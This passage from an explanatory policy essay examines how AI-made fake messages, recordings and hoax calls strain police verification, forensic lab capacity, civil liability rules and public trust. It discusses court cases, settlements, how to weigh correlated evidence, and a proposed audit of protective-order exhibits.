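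The workload rose by only a quarter, but the delay will keep growing as long as more devices arrive than the laboratory can examine. If the laboratory hires enough staff to examine 30 devices a month, it will still need another year to clear a backlog of 60. If officers instead resolve 5 of the 25 cases each month by looking at the phone themselves, the backlog will stay at 60.

Even a three-month wait is far longer than the roughly three weeks before a California protective-order hearing. A real laboratory would also examine a murder victim's phone before a screenshot in a misdemeanor case, so people like Melissa Sims, the Florida nurse, would wait longest. False claims of forgery add as much delay as real forgeries because an examiner must spend the same hours on both.

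AI may eventually make examinations cheaper too. Software can already search text quickly, and a good system might compare a phone's database with its backups in minutes. But it could not give a defendant access to the accuser's phone or make a carrier answer a subpoena sooner. So the claim that checking does not get cheaper at the same pace as generation holds for the most thorough checks, but the simplest ones mainly require someone to remember to do them.

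### Whether lawsuits would make police check

If checking takes effort and police face no consequences for mistakes, they have little reason to check more. In the United States, a person jailed over a fake can sue the officers under Section 1983, a federal civil rights law. The suit usually fails if the officers had probable cause, and a screenshot and a complainant's statement may be enough to establish it.

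The federal appeals court that covers Florida held in *Kingsland v. City of Miami* (2004) that officers may not ignore available evidence of innocence. But a suspect's denial is weak evidence, and a phone provides none until someone examines it.

Officers also have qualified immunity, which protects them unless they broke a rule that earlier cases had clearly established. Few courts have ruled on arrests over unverified messages, so an officer can argue that no earlier case clearly prohibited the arrest. Prosecutors have stronger protection. In *Imbler v. Pachtman* (1976), the Supreme Court held that people cannot sue them for damages over the decision to bring a case.

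Even when plaintiffs win, the officer rarely pays. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor, studied payouts in 44 large jurisdictions from 2006 to 2011 and found that officers paid about 0.02% of the more than $730 million that plaintiffs received. Lawsuits therefore affect officers mostly through the cities that employ them, which may change their policies to avoid another payout.

Two settlements suggest what such changes can achieve. In 2023 Wichita agreed to pay $5 million to the family of Andrew Finch, whom an officer killed after a hoax call. Because the claim concerned the shooting and not the decision to believe the caller, the settlement gives police a reason to approach a house more carefully but not to verify the call. In 2024 Detroit paid $300,000 to Robert Williams, whom police had arrested after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. The city also agreed that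 officers would no longer arrest people based on such a match alone.

The Detroit rule is a better model for fabricated messages. A department could forbid arrests based on a screenshot alone unless an officer has looked at the original message or there is an urgent danger. An officer can follow that rule in minutes, and a court can easily tell whether they did. A general duty to "verify digital evidence" would be much harder to apply.

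Making police more liable for believing fakes could also encourage them to disbelieve people, because they are seldom liable for ignoring a real threat. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Supreme Court rejected a mother's constitutional claim against a town whose police had not enforced a protective order before her estranged husband killed their three daughters. State laws that require arrests in domestic violence cases work against this incentive, but an officer who wants to avoid an arrest can still decide there is no probable cause.

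### What would change if fakes became common

More fakes could do harm in three ways. The most direct is more false reports. Each hoax call takes officers away from other work and sends armed people to somebody's home, and this harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of calls.

Cheap tools also let one person make several fakes that support each other. An accuser might offer a threatening text, a voicemail in the target's voice and a photograph of a damaged door. Diaz and his wife built such a case without AI, but they had to stage events and draw in strangers, whereas software can now supply much of the material.

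Several pieces of evidence are persuasive only if they come from separate sources. Suppose an officer has three pieces of evidence and thinks each is five times as likely to turn up if the accusation is true as if it is false. If they were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 125, taking the officer from even odds to more than 99% sure. But if the accuser could have made all three in one evening, they count for little more than one, which would leave the officer about 83% sure. The officer should therefore count sources rather than exhibits, because a phone carrier's record or a neighbor's testimony would add far more than a fourth file from the same phone.

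A larger set of fakes also gives the fabricator more chances to make a mistake, because the times, places and wording must agree with one another. In *Mendones*, one of the plaintiffs' own exhibits helped expose the false witness. The danger is greatest when nobody has time to compare the items, as in an arrest or a same-day application for a protective order.

The third harm is that officials may stop believing people who tell the truth. An FBI notice lists signs of swatting, including an internet phone number, a call to a non-emergency line and the absence of other callers. A real call from a woman whose partner has attacked her at home could show all three. She may be the only witness, and an internet calling app may be her only phone service. The FBI advises people to consider the signs in context rather than individually, but a tired call-taker who has handled three hoaxes that week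 may not do so.

This loss of trust can happen even if few fakes are attempted, as long as people believe they are common. Measures against false reports can make the distrust worse, because frightened callers making genuine reports also have to answer the extra questions meant to catch fakes.

### The case for doubting the argument

Skeptics can point out that lying to the authorities was always easy. Barriss needed only a telephone, and a person willing to swear falsely could get a protective order without a recording. Around 2008, according to Reason magazine, swatters were already using technology to hide their voices and make calls appear to come from their victims' homes. The security expert Bruce Schneier posted Vice's findings about synthetic hoax calls in *Swatting as a Service* (2023). One reader replied that AI was "a sideshow" and that faked caller IDs and lax internet phone services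 were "98% of the problem." The number is rhetorical, but better call tracing would help against both human and synthetic callers.

The court record also partly supports the skeptics. Only 15 of 929 federal judges reported a deepfake challenge, and Edward Cheng expects jurors to adapt. Only a few of the cases described here, including Pikesville, Riverview, St. Petersburg and *Mendones*, have firm evidence that somebody used AI. Officials exposed three of those four fakes without much trouble.

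The strongest argument that cheaper generation makes the threat larger is that AI has made fake recordings cheap, and a recording persuades people far more than a bare accusation does. The clearest example is Pikesville, where a fake clip led to the principal's removal from his school. An anonymous rumor that he was racist probably would not have done so.

People also often argue that courts have confirmed few fakes because the good ones go undetected. That may be true, but the argument would sound just as convincing if no good fakes existed. The small number of confirmed cases can't be evidence of a large hidden problem, and it is only weak evidence that the problem is small, because so few people have looked for fakes.

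With the court's permission, researchers could audit a random sample of cases in which someone offered a screenshot or voicemail to get a protective order, comparing each item with the phones and carrier records. If 1% of such exhibits were fake, a random sample of 300 would include no fakes only about 5% of the time. Finding none in a sample that size would therefore be good evidence that the share was below 1%, at least for forgeries that phones and carrier records can expose.
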